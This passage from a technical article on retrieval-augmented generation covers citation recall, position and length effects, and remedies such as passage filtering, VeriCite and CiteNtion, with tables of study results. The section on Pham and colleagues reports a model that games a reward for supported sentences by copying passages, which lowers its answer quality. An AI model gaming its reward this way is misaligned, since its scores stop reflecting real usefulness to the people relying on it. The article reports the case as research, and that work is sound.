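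The answer format may also contribute. The MuSiQue prompt asks for every passage needed to verify the answer, but limits the answer to a single phrase with no explanation. The answer "Mary de Bohun" contains no statement about Humphrey's mother, so a citation for her would have no claim to support. A model that wrote out both steps might cite both passages, but CiteControl doesn't test this.

Memory is a less likely explanation. A model might not cite a source for a fact it has memorized, such as who Humphrey's mother was. But on MuSiQue, recall was higher for questions that the models could answer without any passages.

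### Too few citations

When a model's evidence for a MuSiQue question was incomplete, the model had usually given too few citations. In these cases, GPT-5.2 gave an average of 1.0 fewer citations than the question required, and Llama-3.1-8B gave 1.3 fewer. Most of their citations were correct, with precision of 89% and 87% respectively. Models almost always gave at least one citation. Wrong citations were more common on NeoQA, where the irrelevant articles cover the same events as the relevant ones.

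For most models, precision fell from the first citation to the last. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that models list citations roughly in order of confidence. If so, stopping early avoids errors but lowers recall. Consistent with this, models that came closer to the right number of citations tended to be less precise. In incomplete MuSiQue answers, Phi-4 fell short by 0.5 citations and had a precision of 73%, while GPT-OSS-20B fell short by 1.4 and had a precision of 93%.

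The GPT models were an exception, with high precision from the first citation to the last. They might therefore be able to cite more passages without making many more mistakes, although the citations they gave don't show how accurate further ones would have been. Buchmann and Gurevych's remedy, CiteNtion, combines the model's citations with other signals of relevance.

### Why the medical scores were so much lower

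In the medical study, selection recall was only 0.486 for GPT-4o and 0.275 for Llama-3.1-8B. That study differs from CiteControl in several ways, and the effects of only some of these differences can be separated using the published results.

Newer models can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because both tested Llama-3.1-8B. Its recall was about twice as high on MuSiQue as on the medical questions, and close to perfect when one passage was enough. Newer versions may explain the difference for the GPT models, since the medical study used GPT-4o and CiteControl used later models.

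Filtering out wrong answers accounts for about 10 points of the 27-point gap between the two studies. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B's recall on MuSiQue falls from 54.3% to 44.7%.

The other differences are harder to pull apart because they all changed together:

- CiteControl requires between one and four known passages. The medical study counted every passage that gave even partial support, including repeats, which tends to lower recall.
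- The medical passages were the search tool's top results, which tend to be more distracting than passages chosen at random. CiteControl's irrelevant passages come mostly from the datasets themselves. A shared subject alone does little harm, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.6% on RepliQA, where many of the irrelevant passages come from the same document as the right one.
- The medical prompt asked for full answers and allowed outside sources.

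Rescoring the medical citations against the smallest set of passages that covers the same statements would show how much of the gap comes from the definition of relevance. Until then, CiteControl is best read as a measure of what models can do when the required evidence is small and clear-cut.

### Errors after reading all the evidence

CiteControl's main score leaves out wrong answers, which Diehl and Lim studied. They gave 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Each model at first saw only the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs and could open up to six, one at a time. A new call to the same model then answered the question from the text of the opened paragraphs, without the earlier reasoning.

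Of the 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not match the reference answer. The model had read every required paragraph in 1,510 of these cases and had missed at least one in 1,248 (45%), although all of them were available to open. The split varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Haiku 4.5: wrong answers | With a required paragraph unread | GPT-4.1 Mini: wrong answers | With a required paragraph unread |
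|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 457 | 37% | 412 | 53% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 398 | 8% | 344 | 23% |
| MuSiQue | 593 | 63% | 554 | 68% |

Answering a MuSiQue question can require four paragraphs out of 20, which gives a model more chances to miss one. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the models nearly always found the evidence but then failed to produce the expected answer from it.

To test whether missing paragraphs caused the errors, Diehl and Lim added them to the 1,248 incomplete cases and asked again. This produced 335 matching answers (26.8%), compared with 17 (1.4%) when they repeated the call with the same evidence as before. Missing evidence therefore caused many of the errors, but 913 answers still failed to match with all the evidence in the prompt. The original 1,510 failures had also occurred with complete evidence, so 2,423 of the 2,758 failures (88%) occurred or persisted when the model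 had everything it needed.

That 88% overstates how often the models reasoned badly. The scoring required an exact match after minor clean-up, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. On HotpotQA, only 54% of Haiku's answers matched exactly, but their average word-overlap score was 73 out of 100. Some of the 2,423 answers were surely acceptable, but the study doesn't report how many.

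Other results from the study show more directly that models misread evidence they already have. In a version where the models searched 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs, Diehl and Lim compared the answer GPT-4.1 Mini submitted at the end of its search with the answer from a fresh call that saw only the collected text. Out of 909 cases, only the fresh answer matched the reference in 254, and only the submitted answer matched in 33. Again, some of these differences may be in wording. But the error in the Humphrey case persisted even when one system let GPT-4.1 Mini retry with written notes on its failures. The model named Humphrey's mother as his aunt in all five attempts.

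The researchers also gave the models every paragraph at once. On 2WikiMultihopQA, this lowered the word-overlap score by about 6 points compared with giving only the paragraphs the model had chosen, so leaving out irrelevant text helped. On HotpotQA, it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 3 points, probably because the model had left out paragraphs it needed. The other three comparisons showed no clear difference.

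### The position of a passage

In 2023, researchers found that models often overlooked a relevant passage in the middle of a long prompt, an effect called "lost in the middle". This could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They placed the one document containing the answer at five positions among 20 documents and asked 500 questions in each of four languages.

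The right document was placed among 19 random ones, which makes it easy to spot. In English, accuracy at the best and worst of five positions differed by 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Even 2.1 points may be partly noise, because the best of five scores will be somewhat higher than the worst by chance alone. Still, most models did slightly better when the right document came first or last. The gap between positions was larger in some other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic, and smaller when models reasoned at length before answering.

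Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from 2024 on real search results in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*. Arranging five retrieved passages to suit the model's preferred positions worked no better than shuffling them. The best arrangement beat a random order by at most 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. They attribute this to search ranking both relevant and strongly distracting passages highly, so a rule that moves the relevant ones into favoured positions moves the distractors there too. Distractors did more harm at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle.

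For simple factual questions, the position of the relevant passage now has little effect on strong models' accuracy. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse when the answer was in the middle, even when the text nearly filled the model's input limit. Position can still matter on harder tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a maths problem placed among other, unanswered problems. Four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored 16–56 points lower when the problem was in the middle than when it was at the end. But this test places the question itself among similar questions, so much of the loss may come from confusion over which problem to solve.

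### The length of the context

The evidence on how input length affects accuracy appears contradictory. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between a problem's facts and its question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Among commercial models, blank space sharply lowered Claude 3.5's score on these problems but changed GPT-4o's and Gemini's little.

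Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length causes the failures, at least for finding a fact. Small open models had to recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a longer text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96–100% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. Masking the same filler lowered its accuracy by 46 points. Masking therefore seems to create a separate problem, probably because it leaves long gaps in the position numbering that did not occur in training.

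When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the evidence, accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. Nothing in the text indicated which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In shorter texts with no such conflict, accuracy stayed at 97–100%, even though the other statements were worded similarly to the evidence.

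The two studies can both be right, because reciting a fact is easier than solving a problem with it. Liu also found that adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, although neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Both studies used small or older models for their main experiments. A typical retrieved set is also far shorter than 30,000 tokens. Twenty passages of 100 words, for example, total fewer than 3,000 tokens. At that length, the content of the extra passages probably matters more than their number.

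### Tracing a wrong answer

An engineer can find out which stage went wrong by changing the passages and asking the same question again. The procedure needs the original question, prompt, passages and model version:

1. Check that the answer is really wrong and not just worded differently. Then run the original prompt several times in a new conversation to see how often the error recurs. If it appears only half the time, one correct answer after a change proves little.
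2. List the facts that the answer needs and look for each one in the retrieved passages. If one is missing, add a passage that states it and ask again. If the answer is now right, retrieval was at fault. The added passage should supply only the missing fact, because a passage that states the final answer would also hide a reasoning error.
3. If the answer is still wrong, remove the irrelevant passages and ask again. A right answer now points to selection. To check whether the shorter prompt made the difference, replace the removed passages with neutral text of the same length.
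4. If the model fails even with only the required passages, it has misread them or reasoned badly. Ask about each step separately: who was Humphrey's mother, and who was her sister? A wrong reply to either suggests a misreading. If both replies are right, the model failed to combine them.

When a correct answer is missing a citation, the engineer can instead remove the uncited passage to test whether the model relied on it. This test has the usual limits of removal tests.

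The new conversation in step 1 matters because an earlier mistake can influence the next answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models passages containing the answer, with or without the model's own earlier wrong answer in the conversation. When the earlier answer was stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. The other three models lost two percentage points or less.

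When a system runs its own searches, evaluators also need to check whether the model opened the right page and whether it returned an answer. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, but Nemotron and Qwen3.5 opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 26 points for Nemotron and 57 for Qwen3.5 compared with an ordinary search. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. A team that looked only at the final answers might have blamed the search engine for all of these failures. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-bearing documents found by 8.6 points but barely changed accuracy.

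A wrong answer can have several causes, and a change that fixes it may break other answers. The engineer should therefore repeat the procedure on a sample of wrong answers, and also test any proposed fix on questions the models answered correctly. When Diehl and Lim let the models read up to two more paragraphs for any question, 211 answers became exact matches and 83 stopped being exact matches.

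## Improving selection

Developers can change the passages before the model answers, train the model to treat them differently, or check and replace citations during or after the answer. Some of these remedies change only what the model cites, not what it uses, so they can make a correct answer easier to check but can't fix a wrong one.

| Remedy | When it acts | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
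| Filtering passages | Before the answer | What the model can use and cite | One short check per passage |
| Rewriting the search query | Before the search | What the model receives | One extra answer per question |
| Training on distracting passages | In training | What the model uses | Training data and a training run |
| Rewarding supported sentences | In training | What the model writes | Many sampled answers and a checker |
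| Extracting and verifying evidence | During and after the answer | Both use and citations | Up to 12 model calls for five passages |
| Combining citation scores | After the answer | Only what the model cites | An extra pass through the model |

### Asking a model to filter passages

The simplest filter asks a language model about each passage separately and drops the passage if the model judges it unhelpful. Kim and colleagues tested this on the 3,200 passages that experts had labelled for their medical study. The table compares the filters with the models' own citations and with keeping every passage:

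| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, citations in its answers | 0.412 | 0.486 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.697 | 0.324 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, citations in its answers | 0.430 | 0.275 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 0.483 | 0.566 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned as a filter | 0.592 | 0.657 | 0.62 |
| Keeping every passage | 0.217 | 1 | 0.36 |

For GPT-4o, the two F1 scores are almost the same:

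asked directly: 2 × 0.697 × 0.324 ÷ (0.697 + 0.324) ≈ 0.44

citing: 2 × 0.412 × 0.486 ÷ (0.412 + 0.486) ≈ 0.45

Asking directly made GPT-4o much stricter, which raised its precision and lowered its recall. The comparison with the citation scores isn't exact, because the filter judges each passage once, while those scores come from references that can match several passages.

Llama improved on both measures when asked directly. It had often cited outside sources in its answers, so its citations probably understated how many relevant passages it could recognise.

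Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on the experts' labels to output "Yes" or "No" for each passage. For an average question, this filter would keep about 2.3 of the 3.5 relevant passages and 1.6 of the 12.5 irrelevant ones. Training needed only one GPU, so the expert labels were the main expense. The researchers repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest. If passages for the same question were in both the training and test data, the score would be somewhat too high.

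### Filtering and query rewriting on exam questions

Filtering can't supply evidence that the search missed, so Kim and colleagues also tried rewriting the query. The model first reasons through the question and chooses an answer. The system then searches with that reasoning instead of the question. This can remove unimportant details from a long case history or add medical context to a short question.

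On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the fine-tuned filter marked as relevant 32% of the passages found with rewritten queries and 13% of those found with the original queries, but experts didn't check those labels. A wrong first answer could also lead the search to passages that support it.

The researchers tested both remedies on up to 500 questions from each of five multiple-choice exams. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's percentage of correct answers when the search returned 16 passages:

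| Exam | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filtering | Query rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

The full experiment tested 30 combinations of exam and retrieval depth, with six depths from 1 to 32 passages. Filtering alone beat ordinary retrieval in 23 of them and did worse in five. On MMLU-Pro, its best result was 61.5%, with eight passages, which is below the 62.0% that Llama scored without retrieval.

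The headline gains over no retrieval, from using both remedies, are each the best of the six depths:

| Exam | Best depth | Average of six depths |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | +9.0 | +5.5 |
| MMLU | +6.2 | +4.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| MedMCQA | +12.0 | +9.3 |
| MedXpertQA | +8.2 | +4.3 |

Picking the best depth after seeing the results exaggerates the gains, but probably not by much. Choosing 32 passages in advance would have produced the same gains on four exams and a gain of 6.8 points on MedQA. The MMLU-Pro gain wasn't statistically significant.

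GPT-4o gained less from the two remedies, which together raised its best score by 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. They brought no improvement on the other three exams, where it already scored 86–93% without retrieval. Newer models would probably gain even less on questions they can answer from memory. Changing the search tool could not replace the two remedies, because none of the three tools tested was best on every exam.

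Filtering limits what the model can use, because the model never receives the rejected passages. But Kim and colleagues measured only exam accuracy after filtering, so they can't show how much the models' selection precision and recall improved.

### Rejecting the whole retrieved set

*Sieve and Sage* uses a small classifier to read the question and all the passages together. If the classifier finds misleading evidence, the system rejects the whole set without running the larger model, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. For example, the system should reject a set in which one passage names the Burj Khalifa as the world's tallest building and another names Taipei 101. If the classifier finds no misleading evidence, the larger model answers or abstains.

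The method raised accuracy by up to 69.4 percentage points over ordinary models and ran up to twice as fast as earlier systems that relied on an LLM to abstain. But the test counts rejection as correct whenever a set of passages contains misleading evidence, even if it also contains the correct evidence. Rejecting such sets suits a system that can search again or pass the question to a person, but in other systems it would waste many good passages. The misleading documents were also artificial and mostly false, so the results don't show how well the classifier detects passages that are true but irrelevant.

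Another option is to filter inside the answering model. *ReFilter* (2026) proposes adding small components that remove irrelevant features before they reach the main model. This approach requires access to the model's internals, while a separate filter works with any model.

### Training on distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues tried to make models more resistant to distraction by fine-tuning them on highly distracting passages. They paired each of 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages. In half of the examples, one passage was relevant and four were highly distracting, and in the other half, all five were distracting. For comparison, they made two more training sets from ordinary search results, using a reranker for one of them.

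The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's percentage of correct answers on four sets of test questions. "Search training" is the better of the two comparison models in each case:

| Test set | Relevant passage? | No training | Search training | Distractor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 12.8 | 21.0 | 32.0 |
| | Yes | 56.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | No | 8.7 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| | Yes | 61.3 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
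| TriviaQA | No | 39.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 |
| | Yes | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| WebQA | No | 19.0 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| | Yes | 53.8 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

Distractor training raised accuracy by 3.6–11.0 points over search training when no passage was relevant, but lowered it by 0.2–3.9 points when one was. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained more when no passage was relevant (5.3–16.1 points), and when one was, it lost accuracy only on Natural Questions.

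The training changes which evidence the model uses, but the largest gains come from answers that the passages don't support. The model has learned to ignore bad passages and answer instead of abstaining, so the training doesn't suit a system that has to cite its sources.

### Reinforcement learning with noisy passages

Fine-tuning on noisy examples doesn't always help. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single misleading text written for the question lowered the MuSiQue scores of two models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 85.0% to 64.3%.

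The researchers then tried four remedies on the smaller Qwen3-4B. One was an instruction in the prompt, and another was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The other two used reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers, making those that earn a higher reward more likely. One version rewarded only correct answers, and the other also rewarded reasoning that identified the helpful information.

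Averaged over the three question-answering sets in the test, the scores were:

| Remedy | With a random document | With a misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 26.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 58.9 | 27.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.2 | 18.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 53.4 | 27.4 |
| Reward for answers and finding evidence | 57.7 | 29.7 |

The best remedy raised scores by only about three points when models were given misleading text, and not at all when they were given a random document. Lee and colleagues report much larger average gains because their average includes eight other tasks, such as mathematics and using software tools.

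They attribute the harm from supervised fine-tuning to the model forgetting earlier skills. Amiraz and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they trained and tested on similar short factual questions. A builder who fine-tunes a model on noisy passages should therefore also test it on ordinary tasks.

### Training models to support what they write

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for writing sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how this can go wrong. They trained several models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B, with a simple reward:

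reward = supported sentences ÷ all sentences

A copied sentence almost always counts as supported, so Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, its reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of copied words also rose, from 38.8% to 72.8%. Answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of correct short answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

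One solution credits individual sentences. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds information that isn't in the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares the sentence with every other sentence generated for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer.

Pham and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions. In the median case, the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by 38% after training, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. LLM judges rated the trained models' answers about as highly as those of the untrained models.

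This improves how models write from passages, but it doesn't directly teach them to choose relevant ones, because a sentence can receive full credit without helping to answer the question.

Training can reward the citations themselves too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a reward for citations that combines two scores:

citation reward = 0.6 × F1 for content + 0.4 × score for format

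The content score depends on whether an LLM judge rates the cited text as supporting the claim, so it again measures citation support. A model would lose reward if it found good evidence but cited it for the wrong sentence, or if it formatted its citations badly.

Models that run their own searches can learn from how useful each search was. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases part of the training reward on how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the correct answer. A reward for the final answer alone gives every search in an attempt the same credit, and the model learns nothing from it when all its attempts fail. The added reward improves the model's searches more directly than its selection of evidence from the results.

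### Extracting and verifying evidence

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, combine evidence selection with automatic checks on support. Their system works in three stages:

1. The model answers from all the passages and adds citations. A natural language inference model checks each statement against the passages it cites, and the system discards unsupported statements.
2. The model reads each passage separately and decides whether it helps. If so, the model answers from that passage alone. The system checks these statements too and attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
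3. The model combines the surviving statements into a final answer, removing repetition and keeping the citations.

Qian and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2024, on four sets of questions with five passages each. The table compares VeriCite with an ordinary prompt for a cited answer. Citation F1 combines ALCE's two measures of citation support:

| Model | Correctness, ordinary → VeriCite | Citation F1, ordinary → VeriCite |
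|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 26.2 → 25.6 | 44.4 → 56.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 23.2 → 23.8 | 50.0 → 57.2 |
| GLM4-9B | 27.8 → 28.2 | 43.8 → 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 → 27.7 | 48.2 → 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.6 → 30.6 | 47.2 → 57.6 |

On average, VeriCite raised citation F1 by 6–12 points and barely changed correctness. But on ELI5, a set of open-ended "how" and "why" questions, all five models gave less complete answers with VeriCite. Llama3-8B also got fewer MuSiQue questions right (8.4% compared with 12.2%), perhaps because VeriCite's second stage reads passages one at a time and can reject a passage that is useful only in combination with another.

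To find out what each stage contributes, Qian and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran Llama3-8B on ASQA:

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Without the initial answer | 39.2 | 73.6 |
| Without evidence selection | 38.6 | 75.4 |
| Without verification | 41.6 | 68.9 |

Verification therefore improved what the model cited but had almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. Evidence selection improved the answers, which suggests the model was using evidence it would otherwise have missed.

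Although ALCE also scores citations with an inference model, probably little of the gain comes from the system simply removing statements that the scorer would reject. On a sample of 200 questions, using the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 as the verifier gave a citation F1 of 79.2, compared with 80.1 for the inference model. Llama3-8B was a worse verifier, at 73.0.

VeriCite is slow. With five passages, it can make 12 calls to the language model, not counting the inference checks: one for the initial answer, five to judge the passages, up to five to extract evidence and one for the final answer. With 16 passages, it could make 34.

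### Adding the citations a model left out

CiteNtion, the remedy proposed by Buchmann and Gurevych, leaves the answer alone and chooses new citations for it. It gives each passage three kinds of score:

- **Generated citations.** The probability the model gave to the citation when writing it, or zero if it didn't cite the passage.
- **Attention.** How much weight the model puts on the passage while processing the answer. Two of the three attention methods favour the attention heads that best identify useful passages.
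- **Retrieval.** How closely the passage matches the question and answer, according to two search tools.

CiteNtion adds these up:

combined score = constant + Σ (weight × score)

One method combines attention scores with scores from search tools, using weights learned from questions with known evidence, and cites the highest-scoring passages. The two kinds of score complement each other on multi-hop questions. Attention is best at finding the passage that states the answer. Because the search tools also compare passages with the question, they are better at finding the earlier links, which models often leave out.

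The table shows filtered recall on MuSiQue, the hardest part of CiteControl for most models, as percentages:

| Model | Model's own citations | Best search tool alone | Own citations and both search tools | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.1 | 71.3 | 67.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.9 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
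| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 85.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the search tools, and attention adds 1–10 points. For the smallest model, a search tool alone did five times as well as the model's own citations.

The comparison favours CiteNtion, however, because the system took the number of passages each question needed from the answer key and always cited one more. The models had to decide how many to cite and usually cited too few. Filtered recall also doesn't penalise the extra citation, which limits CiteNtion's precision to 2/3 on a question that needs two passages. In real use, a builder would need a rule for when to stop citing.

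The method also helped on long documents outside CiteControl. The average share of statements supported by their two highest-scoring passages rose from 52.7% to 74.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 55.9% to 60.5% for Qwen3-32B.

CiteNtion doesn't require the model to generate additional text, so it uses much less compute than VeriCite. It does need an extra pass through the model, because fast implementations of attention don't store the weights. It also can't use attention with most closed models, but a developer who can get the probabilities of a model's citations could still combine those with search scores.

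CiteNtion changes only what the model cites, so a new citation may be correct without being faithful. Van Dort and Heuss intervened earlier by adjusting the activations that lead to a citation, but they tried this on only one small model.

### Choosing how strict a filter should be

Many filters give each passage a probability of being relevant, and the builder sets the threshold for keeping it. A high threshold loses more relevant passages, and a low one lets in more irrelevant ones. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold depends only on how bad each error is:

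threshold = cost of keeping an irrelevant passage ÷ (cost of keeping an irrelevant passage + cost of losing a relevant one)

Suppose a hospital is building a tool that answers pharmacists' questions about combining drugs. The pharmacists read the cited passages, so they can often spot an irrelevant one, but not a warning that the filter removed. The hospital decides that losing a relevant passage is three times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25.

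Results from Amiraz and colleagues give some support for treating the loss of a relevant passage as a worse error than keeping a distractor. Adding a strong distractor beside the right passage lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6.7 points, while its accuracy on Natural Questions before fine-tuning was 44 points lower when none of the five passages was relevant. The two groups contained different questions, which may explain some of the 44-point difference.

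Now suppose the hospital has a choice of two filters that perform as in Kim and colleagues' experiment: GPT-4o asked directly, which is stricter, and the fine-tuned Llama, which is looser. For 100 questions with 16 passages each, about 347 of the 1,600 passages would be relevant:

| | Stricter filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages kept | 112 | 228 |
| Relevant passages lost | 235 | 119 |
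| Irrelevant passages kept | 49 | 157 |
| Total errors | 284 | 276 |
| Cost, counting each lost passage as three | 754 | 514 |

The two filters make almost the same number of errors, but the looser one's errors do the hospital about a third less harm. The stricter filter would be better only if losing a relevant passage were slightly less serious than keeping an irrelevant one. That could be true if the collection repeated every warning many times, so that losing one copy mattered little.

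The hospital shouldn't rely on the calculated threshold alone, because small models are often overconfident in their relevance labels. It should have pharmacists label a sample of passages from its own collection, count both kinds of error at several thresholds, and choose the threshold whose errors would do the least harm overall. It also needs a rule for questions where the filter removes every passage. For a tool that gives drug warnings, the safe response is to tell the pharmacist that it found no usable evidence.
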